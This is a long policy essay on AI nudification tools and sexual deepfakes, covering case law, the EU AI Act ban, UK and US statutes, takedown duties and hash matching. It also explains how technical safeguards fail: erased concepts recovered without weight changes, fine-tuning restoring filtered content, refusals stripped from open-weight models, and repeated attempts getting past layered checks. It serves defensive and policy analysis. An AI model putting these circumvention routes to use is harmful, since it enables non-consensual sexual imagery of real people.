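US law distinguished the harm from the tool used to cause it before modern generative models existed. In 1996, Congress extended the ban on child sexual abuse imagery to pictures that merely appeared to show a child, and to "morphed" pictures, which were altered to show an identifiable real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on pictures that appeared to show a child, because they could be made without involving a real child.

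Nobody in that case had challenged the ban on morphed images, so the Court did not rule on it and the ban survived. The Court did observe that such images affect the interests of real children. The distinction depends on whether the picture shows an identifiable person, and it applies equally to images made with Photoshop and with a generative model.

*Ashcroft* doesn't settle the law for adults, since free-speech law gives sexual images of adults more protection. But its reasoning supports a rule based on consent, because a fake of a real woman, unlike a picture of an imaginary one, injures the person it depicts.

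### Which policies depend on the answer

The law can define the offence without settling whether AI has created a new kind of harm. If the wrong is making or sharing a sexual image of a real person without consent, the law can ban that regardless of the software used. A ban limited to AI would leave out manual editing and invite disputes about how much of an image a model made.

Automation raises a new question about who made the image. In manual editing, it was the person who edited it, but with a nudification tool it could be the user, the website or the developer of the model. Ding and colleagues found that several US state laws against creating these images don't clearly define who counts as a "creator".

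The case for making suppliers responsible depends mainly on quantity. If only 1% of the 428,000 posts asking Grok to alter women's pictures broke the law, police would have more than 4,000 cases from a single chatbot. The company could stop most such requests by changing one feature. When skilled editors made a few fakes at a time, prosecuting them individually was more realistic.

If the sceptics are right that the reach of propaganda is limited by people's attention rather than by supply, restricting image generators will achieve little. Governments should then concentrate on hidden sponsors, fake accounts and the reasons people want misinformation. Rules against deceptive calls already applied to the fake Biden message, regardless of how it was made.

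For political ads, a rule against inventing quotations would also cover actors speaking invented lines and misleading cuts, which a rule limited to AI would miss. A special rule for synthetic video makes sense only if viewers mistake it for a real recording more easily than they would a re-enactment. That was probably true of the Senate committee's video of Talarico reading his old posts, but not of the one showing him singing in a dress.

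## How can nudification be prevented?

Several parties could stop a nudified image from being made. The model's developer chooses its training data, the company running the model can refuse requests, and the person in the photograph can try to make the photo hard to edit. Governments can ban nudification tools, and suppliers can stop doing business with their operators. Prevention is valuable because deleting an image later does not undo the harm of people having seen it.

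### Removing sexual images from the training data

Developers can use a classifier to score how likely each picture in a collection is to be sexual, then delete everything above a chosen score. They can also find child abuse material by comparing pictures with lists of known illegal ones. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, the web collection used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, and confirmed 1,008 child abuse images in it.

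A strict filter also deletes many innocent pictures of people. Stability AI used one for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained that the model drew people badly, and the company loosened the filter in the next version a few weeks later.

Filtering a model's training data does not guarantee that the model can't produce what its developers removed. Ding and colleagues note that models can generate child abuse images even after filtering. One reason is that a model can combine things it learned separately, such as what children look like and what naked adults look like. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove nearly all the sexual pictures or nearly all the pictures of children.

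Fine-tuning can also restore what filtering removed, which is probably how a filtered video model came to be used for most of the sexual videos on the 4chan board. Filtering still holds up better than most safeguards after a model is published, because users can't just switch it off. They have to teach the model something new, although only one skilled user needs to do this and share the result.

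### Suppressing a concept in a trained model

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a trained model's ability to generate a particular subject. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota et al., 2023) describes a well-known method.

At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise to remove. Call this prediction ε(x) when the model has no text to follow, and ε(x, c) when it has a text c, such as "nudity". The difference between the two is the direction in which that word pushes the picture. The researchers train a copy of the model to respond to the word with this prediction instead:

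ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The number η sets the strength of the effect. If one value in the prediction is 10 without the word and 14 with it, and η is 1, the copy learns to predict 6. The word now pushes the picture away from nudity by as much as it used to push towards it. The method needs no new pictures because the original model supplies the predictions.

Concept erasure greatly reduces nudity in response to ordinary requests, but the model still retains the knowledge needed to produce it. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham and colleagues recovered "erased" subjects despite every erasure method they examined, without changing the models' weights. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning a model on unrelated pictures can accidentally bring back a suppressed subject.

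These experiments mostly tested models that generate images from text. A nudification tool starts from a photograph, which already gives the model the pose, the lighting and the outline of the body. Suppressing a word may therefore be less effective against nudification than it was in these tests.

### Refusing requests and checking pictures

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse typed requests to undress somebody, check whether an uploaded photograph appears to show a child, and run a classifier on the finished picture before the user sees it. The last check is probably the most useful, because it doesn't depend on how the user worded the request.

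A company that runs an AI image editor can block every edit that exposes more of a realistic body than the uploaded photograph did, without having to work out whether the person pictured consented. Some users who want to edit pictures of themselves will be refused, but that is a minor drawback. It is much more serious when a platform removes a genuine photograph because a detector wrongly flagged it.

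Two imperfect checks can be strong together. If the first stops 95% of abusive requests and the second stops 95% of the rest, one request in 400 succeeds. That assumes the checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. Persistence also weakens them:

- The chance that a single attempt fails is 399 in 400, or 99.75%.
- The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.9975 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 78%.
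- So someone who tries 100 times has about a 22% chance of success.

OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of people, but users can get round these blocks (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). A company therefore also needs to suspend users who keep trying.

The best evidence that such checks work is that Grok appears to have stopped undressing women on X after the January restrictions, although users kept requesting these images.

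The checks on an open-weight model are usually separate programs, so anyone who runs the model at home can leave them out. The Hugging Face audit found that people who put models online for others often leave them out too.

### Altering one's own photographs

All these measures depend on somebody other than the person in the picture. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), by Salman and colleagues at MIT, instead describes a program that a photograph's owner can use. It makes tiny changes to the photograph before the owner posts it, so that an AI model edits it badly.

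Many image models first use a component called an encoder to compress a photograph into a compact code. A protective program alters the photograph's pixels so that its code is as close as possible to that of an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey square, while keeping the change to each pixel too small for people to notice. The model then works from something closer to the grey square, so its edit doesn't fit the original photograph.

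In the MIT tests, edits of protected photographs looked clearly wrong. But social networks compress the pictures people upload, and Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein showed in 2023 that JPEG compression can remove this kind of protection. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig and colleagues found that simple processing, such as enlarging the pictures, defeated related tools that artists use to stop models from imitating their style.

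Someone can also download a protected photograph and wait for a newer model that gets past the protection, which was made for the models available when the photograph was posted. The person pictured can't protect photographs she posted years ago or those that friends and schools post of her. Even when the protection works, it may only distort the nude image, which can still humiliate her.

| Measure | What happens when anyone can download the model |
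| --- | --- |
| Filtering the training data | Partly survives, but users can fine-tune the missing content back in |
| Suppressing a concept | Mostly fails, because the knowledge remains in the model |
| Refusing requests | Users can remove the refusals or skip the program that makes them |
| Checking uploads and results | Users can leave the checks out |
| Altering one's own photographs | Doesn't depend on the model's maker, but ordinary processing can remove it |

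Technical safeguards can stop most nudification on a well-run closed service, but can do little to stop a determined person using an open-weight model. Websites and apps that run open-weight models for paying customers fall between these two cases. Their operators could add all of these checks but have no commercial reason to, and a legal ban can provide the missing incentive.

### What the EU ban covers

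On 2 December 2026 the EU began to prohibit AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had approved the wider package of amendments by 423 votes to 57.

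The ban covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity. A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material. Nobody may put a system that generates such material on the EU market in either of two cases:

- Generating it is the system's intended purpose.
- Generating it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

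The second case covers general image editors and chatbots, whose makers can no longer defend themselves by saying they built the tool for something else.

The person depicted must consent to the particular image, and that consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Somebody who agreed to be photographed, or even to pose nude, has not agreed to a generated picture. A service intended for making sexual images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A box where the uploader declares that the other person agreed can hardly meet that standard. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a German campaign group, called for a mandatory consent request whenever a system depicts a real person.

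The ban does not apply to cartoons, to medical images made with consent, or to edits of an existing nude picture that expose nothing more, such as a change of background. It also does not apply to partly nude pictures in which intimate parts stay covered. This is a large gap, because Grok put women in bikinis in many of its pictures. The definition of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks, so the ban may cover some pictures of women in swimwear, but a large share of the pictures Grok made in January would probably be lawful under this article.

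The ban also seems to leave out private users, although Stanciuc writes that it covers anyone who uses an app to make such images. The regulation forbids use only by a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of that word excludes people acting for personal, non-professional purposes. A student who nudifies a classmate's photograph at home would therefore probably fall under criminal law, not this ban.

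### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Critics can fairly object that the standard is vague. A company must have "reasonable and adequate" measures that "reliably prevent" the forbidden result, but the regulation sets no maximum failure rate. A company might therefore refuse harmless edits to be safe, or it could do little and argue that a short list of blocked words is adequate.

The regulation's introductory paragraphs, which guide courts in interpreting it, list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around the measures, and correct failures that it notices or that others report.

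The European Commission has also published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). The public can comment on them until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply for at least five weeks before they can read a final version.

Some vagueness is probably unavoidable. A fixed list of measures would soon be out of date, and companies could satisfy it without preventing anything. The vagueness matters much less for dedicated nudification sites, because a regulator doesn't have to judge how good a site's filters are if its purpose is plainly to undress people without their consent.

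What developers can reasonably be required to do matters most for open-weight models. Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch warned that making developers liable for every possible misuse of such models would hold back research and leave the market to a few large companies. The regulation partly addresses this by making anyone who removes a model's safeguards responsible for the altered system. What is reasonable also depends on how the developer released the model.

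Liability depends heavily on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Retraining a model for several days presumably counts. Loading a ready-made add-on from a model-sharing site takes a few clicks, and if that does not count, the developer of the original model may still be liable. The tools on Hugging Face that undressed a woman on request needed no modification, so the ban seems to cover their operators if they offer the tools in the EU.

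### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, which includes the largest technology companies.

However, Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two figures, €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. Most nudification businesses are probably small enough to qualify. Even if one company earned the entire $36 million a year estimated for all the websites, 7% would be about $2.5 million. The €35 million figure is therefore irrelevant to the typical operator, for whom losing access to customers is the greater threat.

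National authorities enforce most of the ban. Germany's authority is the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new staff positions for its duties under the AI Act, Köver reports. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those inside very large platforms. It would supervise Grok on both grounds. If a national authority asks the office to act on such a system, the office has up to four months to confirm that it will act or explain why it won't.

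Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to EUbusiness. This could help a victim who knows which tool made the fake, but most fakes carry no sign of where they came from.

### The first day of the ban

Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the law, said of these images, "we are stopping it at source" (Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). That morning, Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz, reporting for Indicator, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total.

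The sites seemed to respond to the law mainly by asking users to confirm that they had consent. In the upload test described earlier, eight of ten sites nevertheless began removing the clothes.

The test does not quite prove that the eight sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the test picture did not exist. A site could claim to have a check that recognises real people, although nothing in the test suggests that any of the sites has one. Mantzarlis and Shultz therefore argue that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photographs, or legal protection for tests with real pictures donated by volunteers.

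A first-day check also cannot show whether the ban will work. Authorities had not had time to investigate anyone, and operators with no office in the EU had little reason to leave the EU market before someone forced them to. Repeating the test in six months or a year would be more informative, particularly if it also measured visits from the EU. If the sites block European visitors but those visitors return through other addresses, the number of accessible sites will fall without much change in use.

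### Britain and the United States

Britain has moved to criminalise the tools. In February 2025 the government announced an offence of possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to make child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. In December 2025 it promised a similar offence for nudification tools, and in January 2026, during the Grok episode, ministers said they would add it to the Crime and Policing Bill.

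As announced, the British offence targets people who create or supply tools designed for nudification. It is narrower than the EU ban, which also covers general tools with inadequate safeguards. A narrow offence is clearer, and criminal offences should be clear. But an operator can claim that a nudification tool is a photo editor, and the offence would probably not cover a general chatbot like Grok. Prison deters more than a fine if the police can identify and arrest the operator, but many operators are abroad.

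In the United States, Minnesota has passed one of the strictest laws. It bans technology that adds a realistic intimate part to a picture that did not originally show one, and it sets a penalty of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. If a court counted each image as a violation, the penalty for 1,000 images would be $500 million, so a large company could owe far more under this law than under the EU's.

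xAI sued on 27 July 2026, days before the law took effect on 1 August. It argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and is so broad that it violates the First Amendment. The district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports.

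That decision let Minnesota enforce the law while the case continued (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). xAI appealed the same day, and a federal appeals court then temporarily blocked the law, MPR News reported on 2 October (*U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

The district judge relied mainly on delay and harm, which leaves open whether a state may ban the tool at all. Minnesota can argue that it regulates a product that injures identifiable people. xAI can argue that a tool for making pictures is a tool for expression, and that a ban on adding nudity also covers pictures whose subjects agreed to them. The EU ban would be easier to defend against the claim that it is too broad, because it has an exception for consent and makes allowance for reasonable safeguards.

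In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites under California's existing law on unfair business practices. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of them were offline or no longer accessible in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

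The city's results are good for a single lawsuit, but limited. At the average price of 31 cents an image, a site earns $100,000 from about 320,000 images. A site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else, and Californians can use another site.

### Pressure on suppliers

A nudification site can replace one host or payment company with another, but each change takes time and loses the site customers. These companies are also easier to find than the sites' operators, and most have offices where a regulator can contact them.

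App stores are the most promising place to start, because Apple and Google already review apps before listing them. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent formal questions to both stores, Google Search and Meta, asking how nudification apps reach people through their services and what the companies have done to prevent it. The Commission sent the questions under the Digital Services Act, so it can press the companies without showing that they supplied an AI system. A removed app can reappear under another name, but it loses its ratings and search ranking.

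Advertising is harder to police because advertisers can easily open new accounts. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had repeatedly advertised nudification apps on Facebook and Instagram after Meta removed its earlier ads. Shortly before, the newsletter Faked Up had reported that about 90% of the traffic to the company's service came from those two networks. Display advertising accounts for only a few per cent of the largest sites' visits, so cutting it off would hurt a new service far more than an established one.

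Meta's lawsuit evidently did not solve the problem. On the first day of the EU ban, Mantzarlis and Shultz still found advertisements on Meta's services for the platform behind one of the ten sites. Suing one advertiser costs Meta little. It would be more useful for Meta to check who its advertisers are and where their links lead before taking their money.

Payment companies have shown more power than most suppliers. In May 2025, while card processors were pressing Civitai over its content, it banned models of real people. That changed the rules for the entire site within weeks, although copies of the models survived elsewhere. Dedicated nudification services have been harder to pressure this way because many take cryptocurrency or hide what the customer is buying. Ding and colleagues note that US state attorneys general have written to payment companies and search engines asking them to do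 more.

Shultz and colleagues want to turn such requests into legal duties. They would require app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to take reasonable care not to serve nudification businesses. They would also require search engines to remove every result for a site once the authorities seize its address, and would extend the EU ban to "gateway" pages that link a named woman's biography to a nudification tool.

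Their model for liability is the British offence of failing to prevent a crime. Under Britain's Bribery Act, a company is guilty if someone working on its behalf pays a bribe, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Similarly, a host whose customer ran a nudification site would be liable unless it had made proper checks. Hosts could no longer use ignorance as a defence, but one with millions of customers might avoid the risk by dropping lawful adult sites and art projects too. A duty to act quickly once somebody identifies a nudification site would cause fewer such mistakes, but victims and journalists would have to find the sites.

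Model repositories could check more precisely than hosts, because they can read the code and descriptions of what people upload. In August, AI Forensics built an automatic search for unfiltered tools, which shows that even an outside group can do this with modest resources. A repository could require a working output filter before it lets the public run an image editor on its computers, but it could not enforce this on people who download the model and run it themselves.

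A closed service is less likely to return if the closure destroyed something hard to replace. MrDeepFakes had a large archive to lose, but a typical nudification site stores little of value and can reopen at a new address with a model rented from a wholesaler.

Closing nudification sites has not visibly reduced their total use so far. Most of the sites San Francisco targeted had gone offline or blocked California by June 2025, yet visits to the leading sites seem to have grown since. Use might have grown faster without the closures. Closing a wholesaler that supplies many sites, or all of one operator's sites at once, would probably achieve more than closing sites one at a time.

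## What can be done once an intimate image exists?

Victims can act only on images they know about. Some hear of one from a friend, others from a blackmailer. They then have to find each copy, ask each website to remove it, try to prevent reposts and get search engines to drop the results. If they want somebody punished, they also have to help identify who made it. An adult victim should save the web addresses and some screenshots before requesting removal, because removal also deletes the evidence.

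The speed of removal used to depend heavily on which form the victim filled in. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures of imaginary people on X, then reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all the pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported for non-consensual nudity.

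The reason was probably that a website that ignores a valid copyright complaint risks having to pay damages under US law, while in 2024 no federal law set a similar penalty for ignoring a complaint about an intimate image. But copyright is a poor substitute because it normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so it may help a victim whose selfie somebody nudified but not one whose portrait came from a school photographer.

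### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives websites in the United States a deadline for removing intimate images too. Its criminal offences took effect when President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and its removal duty began a year later.

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove three other things:

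- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image does not concern a matter of public interest.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or did cause it.

For an image of a child, prosecutors need to prove only that the publisher meant to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Threatening to publish a forgery can be punished by up to 18 months if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a child, so the Act also covers blackmailers who have not posted anything.

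The Act's definitions leave some gaps. A forgery must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable viewer, so a defendant could argue that a large "AI" label exempts a picture, even though a label does little to reduce the harm. The Act also covers only nudity and sexual acts, which probably excludes most of Grok's bikini pictures. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't define "publish". A court might decide that sending a fake privately to one person doesn't count as publishing it.

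The removal duty applies to websites and apps that mainly carry their users' content, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, but not to email. The victim, or someone acting for them, must send a signed request with the image's location and a good-faith statement that the victim did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

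The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. A platform that breaks it risks a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). If a platform does not remove the image within 48 hours, victims can report the platform on an FTC website, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

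Two legal questions could still weaken the removal duty. The removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section treats digital forgeries separately, so a platform could argue that it doesn't have to remove fakes. The FTC disagrees, and its view is supported by the Act's definition of a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. Platforms might also invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that protects them from many claims over what their users post, because the new Act doesn't specify how the two laws interact.

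### What the Act has achieved

The FTC started with letters from its chairman reminding 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline (FTC, 2026). On 20 May it sent letters warning 12 nudification companies that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave people no way to request removal. Those warnings are not a formal finding of a violation, according to the FTC's template for them. A removal form would do little for most victims of such a site, since the site usually gives the picture to one customer, who posts it somewhere else.

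The criminal provisions have had more visible results. In June 2026 US authorities seized the two web addresses of CFAKE, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women, including politicians, journalists and athletes. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes this as the first seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted US authorities, who shared their evidence with France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice. Closing the site took work by three countries, and few private victims can expect that much effort.

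James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, pleaded guilty in April. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he made more than 700 images of real and animated people, and that a court sentenced him in September to 15 years in prison.

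That sentence is a poor guide to what an ordinary offender would get. Strahler also admitted to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, and he had threatened his victims with violence. One offence under the Act carries three years at most, so the other crimes probably account for most of the 15 years. He was also easier to identify than most makers, because he harassed his victims by phone. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts think such cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

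### Does the 48-hour rule invite censorship?

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship", mainly because of the incentives it gives platforms. Suppose ignoring a valid complaint costs a platform $53,088, and the platform thinks a particular complaint has only a 1% chance of being valid. Ignoring that complaint costs about $530 on average, far more than a platform earns from almost any picture. Removing the picture costs almost nothing, and the Act protects platforms from claims over good-faith removals when a violation seems apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

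The FTC is unlikely to fine a platform for every mistake, since the Act requires only that platforms "reasonably comply". But the Act gives no right of appeal to someone whose lawful picture is removed. Copyright law lets posters contest a removal and makes people who knowingly send false complaints liable for damages. Critics also pointed out that Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself.

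Supporters reply that the images have little value as speech. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) argues that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Is on Sound Legal Footing* adds that fast removal on a good-faith request is essential to stop the images from spreading. The highest courts of six states have upheld similar criminal laws.

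Those rulings support the Act's offences much better than its removal duty, because prosecutors must prove a criminal case beyond reasonable doubt and most of the state laws had no removal duty. Still, the duty is harder to abuse than critics sometimes suggest, because a moderator can see at once whether a picture contains nudity or sex, and can reject a complaint about a critical article or an ordinary photograph. But a moderator can't see whether the person consented, so false complaints are most dangerous for adult performers, sex educators and people who publish newsworthy nude images. Platforms could show how serious the problem is by publishing how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how often posters object.

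### Britain and the European Union

Britain adopted the same deadline in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The act requires companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of notification and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The government wants a single report from a victim to be enough to remove an image from several platforms. UKTN's *New law requires tech firms to take down non-consensual images* (2026) reports that companies that miss the deadline could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue or lose access to the British market. Individuals can also be criminally liable if a company does not comply with an Ofcom decision about intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

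The EU's Digital Services Act requires every service that stores users' content to let people report illegal material and to decide on reports in a "timely" way, but it sets no fixed deadline. Shultz and colleagues object that this works only after someone has found the image, and that the law's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, whereas most of the 200 websites they searched were small and often outside the EU. But European law does more to protect people who post lawful pictures. Most platforms must explain removals, allow appeals, and suspend people who repeatedly send plainly unfounded complaints.

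| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline after a report | 48 hours | 48 hours | None fixed |
| Copies | Platforms must try to remove known identical copies | Platforms must also prevent new uploads | No general duty to look for copies |
| Main enforcer | FTC | Ofcom | National regulators, and the Commission for the largest platforms |
| Making a fake of an adult without sharing it | Not a federal crime | A crime since 6 February 2026 | Depends on the country |

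A 48-hour limit is much better than three weeks of silence, but it is slow compared with how fast images can be copied, and slower still compared with how fast they can be generated. At its peak rate of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, Grok would have made more than 320,000 in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one.

### Stopping copies with hash matching

Hash matching spares victims from having to find every copy themselves. Software reduces an image to a fingerprint, called a hash, and platforms compare new uploads with a list of hashes of known images. StopNCII, a free service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL, creates the hash on the victim's phone or computer, so the picture never leaves the device. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which look for matches and check any they find against their own rules.

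The fingerprint for a still image has 256 digits, each 0 or 1. The software shrinks the picture to a small grey square and describes it as a mixture of wave patterns, much as JPEG does. It keeps the 256 broadest patterns and writes a 1 for each that is stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. These digits hold far too little information to rebuild the picture.

Compressing or slightly resizing a picture hardly changes its broad patterns, so the copy's fingerprint differs from the original's in only a few of its 256 digits. Platforms typically treat two pictures as the same if no more than 31 digits differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about half, or 128, so they almost never match by accident. Mirroring or heavy cropping can prevent a match.

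A newly generated picture also defeats the matching software. If someone generates another image of the same woman in a different pose, most of the broad patterns change, and the software is no more likely to match the two than to match pictures of strangers. This is a minor weakness for leaked photographs, because the person who leaked them has a limited number and can't take more. But someone with a nudification tool can replace a blocked image in a minute for less than a dollar. Britain's goal of a single report is therefore realistic for leaked photographs but not for fakes that somebody keeps regenerating.

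Undressing edits may be a partial exception. Two edits of the same photograph share its background, face and pose, so their fingerprints could be close enough to match. But then both may also match the original, and a platform that relied on the fingerprint alone could block the victim's own unedited photograph.

Platforms could find new fakes by searching uploads for the victim's face. YouTube already offers some creators a tool that does this. Such searches would help victims whom one person targets repeatedly, but victims would have to give the platform a record of their face, and the platform would have to scan the faces of everyone else in its uploads.

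Hash matching also needs a copy of the image, which a victim who has only heard about a fake may not have. It works only on platforms that take part, and sites dedicated to sexual fakes have no reason to. Where companies do use it, it can work on a large scale. In September 2024, Microsoft said it had used StopNCII's fingerprints to act on 268,899 images in its search engine, Bing. In Britain, Ofcom opened a programme in September 2026 to check whether services with a high risk of intimate image abuse use such measures (*Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, 2026).

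### Removing search results

After a website is gone, a search for a victim's name may still show that the site had a page about her. Shultz found 47 CFAKE records in Google's results more than a month after the site was seized. In late September, more than three months after the seizure, searches for ten members of the European Parliament still returned results from the site.

These leftovers are much less harmful than the images, because the links no longer lead to them. But an employer who searches for a job applicant may still see her name beside the name of a pornographic site. A search engine normally drops a page after it revisits the address and finds nothing. A seized address usually shows an official notice instead, which may be why the records last so long.

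European data protection law gives people a right to have such results removed, but they must request this one address at a time. Shultz and colleagues propose dropping all results for a seized site at once. This seems an easy improvement, since a seizure notice is public and nobody needs to judge each page separately.

### Pursuing the maker

A victim who knows who made the image can go to the police or sue. However, according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, the Take It Down Act does not give victims a right to sue, and courts have not settled whether the 2022 federal right to sue over intimate images covers fakes. State laws may fill this gap, but they vary. In most cases the harder problem is identifying the maker, as on the largely anonymous 4chan board.

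Laws against deepfakes have not visibly reduced the number of victims. In the audit of national parliaments, Shultz found that members in countries with such laws were no less exposed than those elsewhere, and attributes this to poor enforcement rather than to the laws themselves. Enforcement is weak. In Italy, for example, which made spreading deepfakes a crime in October 2025, the authorities act only if the victim complains.

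But the audit can't show that the laws failed. Several were less than two years old, and the search could pick up fakes that predated the laws. People in other countries may have made the images, so an Italian politician's exposure depends partly on those countries' laws. Governments may also have acted first where the problem was worst, which would hide any benefit. A better test would compare how many new fakes appeared before and after each law.

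Seizing websites had a more measurable effect. Shortly before Shultz published the audit, the Manhattan District Attorney's office seized eight web addresses, which ended the exposure of 19 members of parliament. The same images may have since appeared on other sites.

### Should making a fake be a crime if nobody shares it?

In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, was already a crime. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains that since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. In the US, the Take It Down Act covers only publication and threats. Congress Docket's *§2. Digital forgeries of intimate visual depictions* summarises a proposed law that would go further, with up to five years in prison for anyone who recklessly produces a forgery without consent.

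If the central wrong is using someone's likeness sexually without consent, the maker commits it before sharing anything. A creation offence also lets the police act before the images are posted, for example when a woman finds fakes of herself on a colleague's phone.

The main practical objection to a ban is that police can rarely discover a private file without searching someone's devices, so they would mostly find such files while investigating something else. The law might therefore deter few people and fall mainly on those the police already suspect. It could also criminalize many teenagers. In the United States, a ban would face a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that states can't punish people for having obscene material at home, but in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it allowed them to ban the possession of child abuse images because those images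 harm real children. A fake of a real adult falls somewhere between these two cases.

The objection about searches is weaker for the British ban on requests. Grok's users on X made their requests in public, so the police could have found them without searching anyone's phone, although not all of those requests were for images that the law would count as intimate. The ban also covers people on boards like 4chan's who supply a photograph and ask a stranger to make the image. On balance, a creation offence seems worth having, mainly for cases where a victim or a public post has already revealed the evidence.

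### Schools

Schools often learn about a fake before the police or the platforms do, and their responses have varied. In 2024 a school district in Beverly Hills expelled five pupils for making and sharing fake nudes of their classmates. A private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, received a tip about such images in November 2023 but did not report it to the police, who learned of the images months later. Prosecutors identified about 60 victims.

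Reporting quickly matters most, because every later step depends on it. Staff should not collect or forward the images, since copying sexual pictures of children can be a crime. Pupils can use Take It Down, a service from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that helps people remove intimate images showing them before they were 18. The service shares its name with the Take It Down Act but is separate from it, according to the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*.

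### Who has to do the work

Most of these remedies require the victim to act first. If a fake appears on 20 websites, she may have to send 20 signed requests and then check after two days whether each site has complied. The FTC suggests that platforms give each request a tracking number, which would help, but she would still have to track each request separately.

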